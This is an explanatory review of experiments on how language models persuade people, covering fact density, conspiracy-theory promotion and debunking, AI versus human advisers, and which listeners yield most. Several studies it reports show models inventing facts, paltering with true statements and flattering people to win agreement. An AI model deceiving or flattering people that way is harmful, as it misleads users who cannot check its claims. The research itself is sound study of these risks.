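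Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people described an AI's opinions as hard-coded, which would leave little point in arguing with it. If that is right, part of the AI advantage could come from how people treat an AI, as well as from what it writes. The topics were trivial, though, and people might argue harder about abortion or immigration, whether they thought their opponent was an AI or a person.

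The bigger unknown is who would choose to have such conversations. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments had signed up for online surveys, many for several sessions. AI's lead also appeared in their first session, so it didn't depend on practice. But people who would never agree to take part might react differently, and they are also the most likely to close a campaign's chatbot when it opens.

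This matters for the fourth link, because the harm to a group depends on how often its members meet a persuader as well as on how far they move. Suppose that the larger of the two figures, 7.0 and 5.4 points, does belong to people who know less, and that 10% of them talk with a political chatbot, compared with 15% of people who know more and are more interested in politics. AI's extra effect, averaged over everyone in each group, would be 0.70 points among those who know less and 0.81 among those who know more. People who know less would therefore be less affected as a group, even though they would be more vulnerable in any given conversation.

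Covert AI accounts could reverse that again, since people don't choose to encounter them. Someone who would never open a political chatbot may still read AI-written replies under a local news story.

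## What makes AI arguments persuasive: facts, volume or signs of expertise

When researchers limited AI to human speed, it made about two-thirds fewer checkable claims and was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. Much of its persuasiveness therefore seems to come from facts. These may give people good reasons to change their minds, or a long run of names, dates and percentages may look like expertise to someone who can't check any of them. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) suggests that vocabulary may have a similar effect. In the experiment it describes, GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader, and its greater use of long words may have made it seem more authoritative.

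The fourth link is more plausible if facts persuade people as signs of expertise, because AI's advantage should then be largest among people who rely on such signs.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest body of evidence comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers counted the checkable claims in the conversations and had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

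The team wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive, so they varied several features of it.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the best of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model or its training personal information | 0.4 |

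The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to select the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. They report that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Across the study, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

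The most effective instruction, to focus on facts and evidence, increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Models given this instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political scientists have recommended did worse than that basic instruction: recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening sympathetically and exchanging personal experiences.

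Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves. These percentages describe differences between versions of the AI, so they don't explain why some listeners were persuaded more than others.

Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone and the length of its replies. Later claims may also add less than earlier ones. In the 2026 experiments, limiting AI to human speed reduced its output by about 25 claims and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim.

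Density may also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found a benefit from conversation when Argyle and colleagues didn't. In Hackenburg's study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A conversation has room for many more facts than a short message, but Argyle's team deliberately kept the core arguments similar in both formats.

### More facts, and more false ones

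In fact-checking, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the most persuasive versions of the AI tended to be the least accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. When the team told it to focus on facts, that share fell from 78% to 62%.

The team also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

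| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on initial opponents, in points | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in a maximally persuasive one. True claims also increase, from about five to about sixteen. Someone talking to the more persuasive AI may have no way to tell the true claims from the false ones.

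Accuracy may fall because a model runs out of solid facts when it has to produce a lot of them. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. In one condition that supports him, the team told a large open model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

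### Taking the facts away

If facts make AI arguments persuasive, an AI that can't use them should persuade much less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), the election study that Tadepalli mentions. Models argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States, for the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Voters rated their preference between the two candidates on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, some of them talked to a model told not to use facts or evidence.

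The table gives the difference in final preference between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other.

| | People | AI free to use facts | AI barred from using facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | – |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Without facts, the effect fell by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland, but the effect in Poland didn't fall significantly when the model had no personal information about the voter. The measured effects combine movement in opposite directions, so one conversation in Canada moved people by roughly 5 points. This makes the effects smaller than they look beside Hackenburg's.

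The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation in which the AI argued for him using facts, and by 2.5 points when it argued without them. In Poland, barring the AI from using facts made no significant difference to how people said they would vote in the first round.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point to further supporting evidence in their commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Lin's team classified the models' replies by 27 persuasive strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive.

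Research on conspiracy theories gives even clearer evidence that facts matter. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers explain their theory to GPT-4 Turbo, which then countered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A follow-up, *Just the Facts*, compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people. The effect persisted when people knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to argue without counterevidence.

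Gordon Pennycook told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did", provided it relates to what people actually believe. The experiments show that an AI needs facts to persuade people, but they don't show whether people respond to the reasons or to the appearance of knowing a lot, because taking the facts away removes both.

The conspiracy effect also survived when the AI was concise, which is a better clue. If people were responding to sheer volume, a shorter case should have persuaded them less. But with only about 160 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. In the same experiment, people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational use of evidence. We would expect them to say this whether facts or volume had persuaded them, since few people would say that an impressive number of statistics changed their minds.

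### When the facts are invented

Comparing arguments for true and false claims is a sharper test of what persuades people. An AI should be more persuasive when arguing for true claims if people judge the quality of its reasons, but about equally persuasive for both if they respond to whatever looks like evidence.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved, on average, in the direction the AI argued, on a 100-point scale.

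| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote the theories. It usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

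Except when the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, the models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and said it gave them more new information. Across all four experiments, however, people rated the debunking AI slightly higher in conversations where the AI followed its instructions. Costello and colleagues conclude that whether this kind of argument persuades listeners does not depend on whether it is true. A claim has to look like a fact, and people can't check it in the middle of a conversation.

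Evidence from the elections supports the same conclusion. Vargiu and Nai note that, in all three countries, models made substantially more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. Yet in Canada, the AI increased intentions to vote for the candidate it argued for by about 5 percentage points, whether Conservative or Liberal, averaged across conversations with and without facts.

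The accuracy instruction complicates this apparently strong support for the idea that facts merely signal expertise. The instruction cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it had to stick to the truth. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. The average number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, falling from 12.6 to 12.0.

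Twelve mostly true claims were less persuasive than twelve partly invented ones, presumably because an invented fact can be made to fit the argument exactly, while a true one often has to be stretched. The averages include the debunking conversations, so the number of claims supporting the theories may have fallen more than the averages show. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless people respond to the content of the claims, not just their number.

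### Trusting the facts and reasoning from them

Both explanations can be partly right. A listener may take each fact on trust and then draw a sensible conclusion from it. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. This person responded strongly to evidence both times, but made the mistake the first time of accepting invented evidence, which reasoning alone can seldom detect.

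People in the first experiment generally responded to corrections like this. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The drop is encouraging evidence that corrections can work, but it doesn't show that people had become better at judging claims, since they again had to take the AI's word for it.

A further mistake is possible even when every fact is true. Suppose a listener starts out 50% sure of a claim and hears twelve facts, each of which would be 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim were true. Treating them as independent pieces of evidence, the listener multiplies the odds by 1.2 twelve times:

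$$1.2^{12} \approx 8.9, \qquad \frac{8.9}{1 + 8.9} \approx 0.90$$

Suppose a listener is 50% sure of a claim, hears an AI give twelve facts that suggest it is true, and becomes 90% sure. If the AI could have found twelve equally suggestive facts whether or not the claim was true, hearing them is no evidence for it, and the listener should still be 50% sure. The listener's mistake is to treat facts that an advocate picked as if they had turned up by chance.

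When the standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, or using true statements to mislead. People can avoid being misled this way without checking any facts, by asking what the other side could have said. More able people might be quicker to ask, which would give them some protection, but these experiments didn't measure intelligence.

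Debunking did have an advantage over promoting a theory in two respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, but rose by only about 9 points after Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had promoted the theory. People may be more cautious about supporting a theory in public than about partly believing it.

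### How long the effects last

In Petty and Cacioppo's model, opinions last longer when people have thought about the reasons for them, so lasting effects would support the idea that facts persuade people by giving them reasons to consider. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third remained after more than a month.

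The election figure is less reliable than it seems. It comes from comparing each person's immediate change in opinion with the same person's change by the follow-up. When the team directly compared people who had heard opposite cases, about a quarter of the effect remained, and it was no longer statistically significant. People who remembered something from the conversation also didn't keep significantly more of the change. This counts slightly against the idea that people keep the new opinion because they remember the reasons for it, although someone can forget an argument and keep the conclusion.

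Lasting effects also don't show that the reasons were good. A false statistic that someone believed and thought about could change their opinion for as long as a true one, and the experiment would record the same result in both cases.

### Which listeners move further

AI's lead was probably smaller among people who knew more about the issue. This fits either explanation, because such people have heard more of the facts before and should also be better at spotting bad ones.

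In *Just the Facts*, the AI's debunking had a larger effect on people higher in actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. This is some evidence that facts persuade by giving people reasons, because these people should be more inclined to weigh evidence and less satisfied by the appearance of it.

People who trust AI more seem more likely to defer to it. Costello and colleagues measured the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust in AI. In Canada, trust in AI was also the most important of the traits that Lin's team used to predict whose views would move furthest. Frequent AI users were more resistant in the conspiracy experiments, where the gap was 4.2 points narrower among them, perhaps because they had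 seen chatbots make mistakes.

More educated people were also slightly more resistant, by 1.6 points, but this result only just reached statistical significance. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if people who trust AI accept more of its facts and open-minded people give more weight to the facts they accept. Trust would then affect how many of the facts can influence people, much as reception does in McGuire's model.

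### What people think they are talking to

An AI label is itself a cue. People might trust a machine because it seems impartial and well informed, or distrust it because it seems cold or unreliable. Researchers can test the label's effect by having the same model write all the replies and changing only what people believe about the source. Three studies have done this, and each found a different result.

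In experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in 2026 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the AI label made the model more persuasive. They attribute this to people arguing back less, which would deprive them of one of the usual defences against a weak argument.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference in how much GPT-4o changed people's minds when it was introduced as an "expert" rather than as an AI. It argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Confidence fell by an average of 10 points for the conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Making the AI sound more human didn't matter either. In the expert group, at least 45% of people clearly thought they were talking to a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

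So an invented credential did not make the AI more persuasive here. This is evidence against the idea that its facts persuade people mainly by making it look expert, because a credential should then have helped too. But people may already think that an AI knows as much as an expert. A stronger test would also introduce the same AI as someone with no relevant knowledge, as Petty and colleagues did with the high school class in 1981.

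Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. People discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with the chatbot. Compared with a control group, their confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points if they knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points if they thought it was human. Expertise doesn't explain the difference, because the chatbot's human personas were a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker, none of them a medical authority. The choice of persona also made no difference.

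People who believed they were talking to a human rated their partner as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the human label's persuasive advantage. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made the partner seem more neutral.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group, but had no equivalent reason to exclude suspicious people from the AI group. If people who doubt what they are told are harder to persuade, removing them would make the human label seem more persuasive than it was. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people had similar initial beliefs and education to the rest, but that doesn't rule out a difference in suspicion.

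The COVID-19 study also did not confirm Tomaino's explanation. People didn't argue back significantly less with the AI, and any difference seems to have gone the other way. The topics may explain this, since people probably defend beliefs about their health harder than views on when to exercise. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments.

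Doubts about an AI's neutrality can make it less persuasive on economic questions, too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and towards the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people had heard that it was politically biased. Such a warning doesn't help people judge the economics, so they may discount good arguments along with bad ones.

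## Whether less able people yield more to AI

In four experiments published in November 2026, Jones and colleagues showed that people who know an AI's record can be more selective about when to trust it. The experiments also compared AI advisers with human ones and looked at who resisted AI best, so they come close to directly testing whether AI persuades less able people more easily. A complete test would measure everyone's intelligence and then have either an AI or a person argue with them.

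### Learning which advisers to trust

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions, each with two possible answers, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. People answered all 30 and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered those five again.

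In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. The first three experiments involved 671 students at an American university and GPT-4.5. In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults talked to either GPT-5 or another participant. The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

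| | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, right answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment, answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment, right answers shown | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third experiment, answers not shown | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth experiment, AI, right answers shown | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth experiment, human, right answers shown | 51% | 45% | – |

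People learned to distrust a bad AI adviser only if the researchers showed them the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

The figures for the third experiment are lower because it ended on a question that people had answered correctly and were, on average, 95% sure about. Even so, two-thirds of them gave up the right answer when the AI had a perfect record. This was not unreasonable, because the AI had already corrected them twice when they were confident and wrong, and Goldman thought a track record might be the evidence that serves novices best.

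The 61% who followed an always-wrong adviser in the first experiment are harder to defend, since they had just seen it fail four times. But they were very unsure about the final question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the adviser's real influence was smaller than it appears.

People did sometimes notice bad arguments without help. In the third experiment, when nobody showed participants the answers, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it in the first four conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet noticing bad arguments didn't make them warier of the always-wrong adviser in the fifth conversation. They seem to have been sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

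### A bare answer compared with an argument

The third experiment also tested what happens when an AI gives no reasons. Some students saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. In the last round, 17% of them switched to its answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

The one-line message is close to a pure cue, since it offers only the word of an AI. When people could check the messages, they learned how reliable the cue was and responded sensibly. After seeing the right answers, 25% followed a message from an assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong.

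Most of the AI's persuasive effect in this experiment therefore came from the conversation. The AI argued for a wrong answer every time, so people weren't necessarily persuaded by good reasoning. The comparison is also slightly biased against the one-line message, because the instructions called it a hint from an "experimental" assistant, while people in conversations were talking to "an advisor".

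### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. These figures include conversations where the person and the adviser agreed from the start. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and 48% of the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages came at about the same pace as the AI's but were about a quarter as long, and they used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters are a much better guide to how AI compares with skilled persuaders.

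A good record helped the AI but not the human advisers. One likely reason is that the humans explained even right answers badly. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". When arguing for a right answer, the humans made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

### Right and wrong answers

An adviser's record can affect how persuasive its next argument is, so the fairest comparison of true and false claims uses conversations where the AI's record was unrelated to whether its current claim was true. In these conversations, the AI persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

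This advantage depended on how confident people were in their own answers. According to the team's statistical model, being right raised the AI's chance of persuading people by about 1 percentage point when they were 50% confident, and by about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from people who had started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their chance of giving in to the AI fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

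Confidence alone can't explain this, because people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Those who were confident and right probably had some knowledge to check the AI's argument against. If so, ability may protect people mostly on questions where it has already helped them find part of the answer, and people tend to ask an AI other questions.

The human advisers' success depended more on being right than the AI's did. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, while the AI persuaded 78% and 63%. The AI's lead was 13 points for right answers and 30 points for wrong ones. The difference between those leads could be due to chance, although the AI also had a larger lead for wrong answers in the quiz with paid persuaders.

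Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had themselves rejected, succeeding 26% of the time. Most people probably find it hard to make a good case for something they think is false, and language models don't have this difficulty.

People who argued back sometimes got GPT-4.5 to concede. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. A person who can work through the doubling has an advantage on this question. Across all the questions, GPT-4.5 conceded more often when people disagreed with it at the outset. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The team had removed the sourdough question by then, which explains part of the change, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions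 too.

### Flattery and authority

Jones and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical proofs, flattery and appeals to authority. They then examined which features were associated with success when the person initially disagreed with the AI.

They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies those odds. The last column of the table shows what each odds ratio would mean for an AI that otherwise succeeds 70% of the time.

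| Feature of the AI's messages | Odds ratio | Success rate, if 70% without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 78% |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 78% |
| Appeals to authority | 0.56 | 57% |
| Acknowledging the person's view | 0.39 | 48% |

Appeals to authority are the standard example of a persuasive cue, but their association with failure doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that such cues persuade people. The researchers didn't choose which conversations would contain one. The AI wrote its messages in response to the person, so a person's stubbornness may have led to the appeals to authority. For example, the AI may cite a textbook as a last resort when someone rejects an explanation, and tell someone who is starting to agree that they are thinking clearly. Appeals to authority would then be associated with failure, and praise with success, even if neither had any effect.

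The AI cited authorities more often when the person initially disagreed with it, and flattered more often when the person initially agreed. The analysis of success left out people who agreed from the start, but it couldn't remove every difference in how open the others were to persuasion. Appeals to authority were also rare, appearing in 6% of all conversations.

Two further checks gave more support to flattery than to the other features. When the team analysed the features together, only flattery and misleading statements were still associated with success, and human raters had often disagreed about which statements were misleading. When the team analysed only the AI's first message and adjusted for several features of what the person had just written, flattery had an odds ratio of 2.49. This makes it less likely that the AI was merely responding to someone who had already been persuaded,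 but a friendly or curious opening message could still have prompted both the flattery and the agreement.

GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. It still won over most people who disagreed with it, so an AI can't need flattery to persuade people. To find out how much flattery adds, researchers would have to have the AI flatter a randomly chosen group of people and not the rest.

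### Who resisted best

In the first three experiments, the students also filled in a questionnaire measuring ten traits that might make them persuadable. Need for cognition had the clearest relation to resistance. For each standard deviation higher a student scored on it, the AI was 3.9 percentage points less likely to win agreement. This result just missed statistical significance after the team corrected for testing ten traits. The corresponding result for changes in confidence, 3.6 points, remained significant after the same correction.

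A student one standard deviation above average would therefore give in about 8 percentage points less often than one equally far below average. This difference is modest compared with the effect of feedback in the third experiment, where showing people the right answers cut the success rate of an always-wrong AI from 48% to 21%.

The need for cognition result averages responses to right and wrong advice, so it may partly reflect stubbornness rather than better judgement. The students also answered the questionnaire after their conversations. Some had just learned that an AI had talked them out of right answers, which may have affected how they described their own thinking.

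Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no detectable protection. In probability, people who rated themselves more highly were if anything slightly easier to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts.

People's scores on the 30 questions would be a poor measure of ability, even though the questions look like a reasoning test. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and the average score was 49% with two options to choose from. In the first experiment, individual scores ranged from 30% to 67%, which is no wider than we would expect if everyone had guessed.

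### When people who like thinking change more

In Italy, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They had 770 adults discuss climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation with one of four language models once a week for four weeks. People higher in need for cognition reported more opinion change, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or more trusting of AI.

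*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) measured opinion change with a single question, which asked people after the conversation how much it had changed their opinion. People who enjoy thinking may report more change because they notice small shifts that others miss, or because they like to see themselves as open to argument. Participants' answers to a separate question, about how convinced they were of their initial arguments, changed little over the four weeks.

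The conversations also differed from those in the American experiments. In the Italian study, the models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments and keep them on the topic, and people could change their minds in any direction. Jones and colleagues gave their AI a fixed answer to defend, often the wrong one. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people high in need for cognition should be more persuaded by good arguments and less by bad ones. Both results would fit this model if the Italian conversations contained better arguments, but neither study tested this.

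Many people also left the Italian study early, and 29% of the 2,644 who registered finished all four sessions and passed the quality checks. People who dislike thinking are probably the least likely to spend four weeks debating a chatbot and writing at least 50 words about it each time. The title's claim that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people therefore goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of associations with a self-rating among people who stayed.

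### A study with an intelligence test

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, measured ability much more thoroughly. They gave the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a set of ten tests that produces a full IQ score, to 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. They knew of no earlier study that had directly measured cognitive functioning and asked whether lower functioning affects how people revise a judgement after receiving a language model's response.

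The participants considered two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, they could save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, they could save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. They rated how appropriate the action was on a six-point scale. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and rated the action again.

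32% of people changed sides in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the odds of changing sides were 6% lower for each extra IQ point, after adjusting for age group, trust in AI, experience with language models and how sure people had been. If someone with a typical score has a 37% chance of changing sides, someone scoring 15 points higher would have about a 19% chance, and someone scoring 15 points lower about a 60% chance.

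This large effect supports the claim that AI persuades less able people more easily. It also fits McGuire's model. Everyone read the argument aloud, so differences in reception may have been small, in which case differences in yielding would decide the result. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 12% to 30% for the person 15 points higher.

In the switch dilemma, IQ had no clear effect, with an odds ratio of 0.99 per point. With only 130 people, the difference between this and the 0.94 in the footbridge dilemma could be due to chance, so the results don't show that intelligence matters for one dilemma and not the other. The footbridge result may also be due to chance, since the team had not registered its analysis in advance.

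Also, no participants rated the dilemmas twice without hearing an argument in between. Someone who moves from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as having changed sides. If less able people give less consistent answers when asked the same thing twice, they would count as changing sides more often even if the AI had no influence on them.

Comparing the two age groups casts some doubt on the idea that raw reasoning ability protects people. The groups had similar average IQs (119 for the students and 116 for the older adults) because IQ is scored relative to people of the same age. In absolute terms, the students did much better on most of the tests, averaging 21 points to the older adults' 15 on one that involves completing a pattern of shapes. If raw reasoning ability explained the footbridge result, far more older adults than students should have changed sides. The study found that 41% of the older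 adults and 32% of the students did, with no clear difference between the age groups across the two dilemmas. The older adults were more confident in their first answers, which may have made up for slower reasoning.

How sure people were of a particular answer mattered in this study too. In both dilemmas, people who found the choice difficult were more likely to change sides. In the switch dilemma, so were people with less confidence in their answer. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. Neither dilemma has a right answer, so Tamura and colleagues can't say whether the people who changed sides were misled, accepted a good point or let the AI do some of the thinking.

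### Why students are the wrong people to ask

Among the students in the Japanese study, ability showed no relation to changing sides in either dilemma. That may only be because the students were too similar in ability for a relation to appear. The standard deviation of their IQ scores was 8.1, compared with 15.0 among the older adults.

Psychologists call this problem range restriction. A correlation between ability and behaviour depends on how much of the variation in people's behaviour is related to ability and how much comes from other things, such as mood, topic and luck. Universities select students partly by ability, which reduces the variation related to ability but leaves the rest about the same.

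To see how much this matters, put ability and opinion change on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1 in the population. If their correlation is *r*, opinion change rises by *r* for each unit of ability, and the variance that ability doesn't explain is 1 − *r*². Now take a sample in which ability has a standard deviation of only *u*. The part of opinion change that goes with ability has a standard deviation of *ur*, and the unexplained part stays the same. The correlation in the sample is therefore

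$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{u^2 r^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

If the true correlation is 0.30 and the students' scores are 60% as spread out as the population's, the correlation among the students will be about 0.19. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% probability takes about 85 people, while detecting one of 0.19 takes well over 200.

In the Japanese study, the students varied only 54% as much in ability as the older adults. If the true correlation were 0.30 among the older adults, this narrower spread would reduce it to about 0.17 among the students. A simple test would detect it about three times in four with 74 older adults, but only about one time in four with 56 students. We might therefore find a relation in one group and not the other even if ability mattered equally at both ages.

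Range restriction shrinks only some statistics. In the calculation above, opinion change still rises by *r* for each unit of ability, so an effect stated per IQ point should be about the same in students and the public, though harder to estimate among students. An effect stated per standard deviation shrinks if the standard deviation is the sample's own. Jones and colleagues' figure of 3.9 points is stated this way, so it would be larger for the public if students vary less in need for cognition than the public does.

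All of this assumes that the relation is linear. If AI were especially persuasive only among people with very low scores, a study of students would miss the effect, and no formula could recover it. Even the older adults in the Japanese study scored above average for their age.

### Political experiments

Experiments on politics usually recruit a wider range of people, but measure traits other than intelligence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 American adults consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most of the proposals, people first talked to a language model for three minutes. Some models had instructions to argue for one side, while others just discussed the topic.

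Models told to argue for a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models without such instructions. The models without instructions had no detectable effect.

Political scientists have often found that only poorly informed voters are easy to sway. The team therefore preregistered tests of whether the effect depended on people's interest in politics, the range of news they followed, their trust in language models, their familiarity with them, or how neutral they thought the models were. None of the five made a significant difference once the team corrected for the number of tests. Interest in politics and range of news were the closest the team came to measuring political knowledge, and it used education only as a control variable.

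These null results are weaker evidence than they may seem. When a model was arguing for a side, each additional standard deviation of political interest multiplied the odds ratio for persuasion by 0.76, which would make the effect just under a quarter smaller on the scale Aldahoul and colleagues used for their analysis. The estimate was barely significant before correction, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to one nearly twice as large. When the model had no side to argue for, the estimate went the other way, so they reasonably treat both as noise. But the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate difference between more and less interested voters.

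One other result survived correction in the analysis that pooled all the conversations. People moved about 6 points less when the model argued against their own party. The team had expected no difference, and a pilot study had suggested the reverse, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a voter's party may affect persuasion more than the traits researchers usually associate with gullible voters.

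### The results side by side

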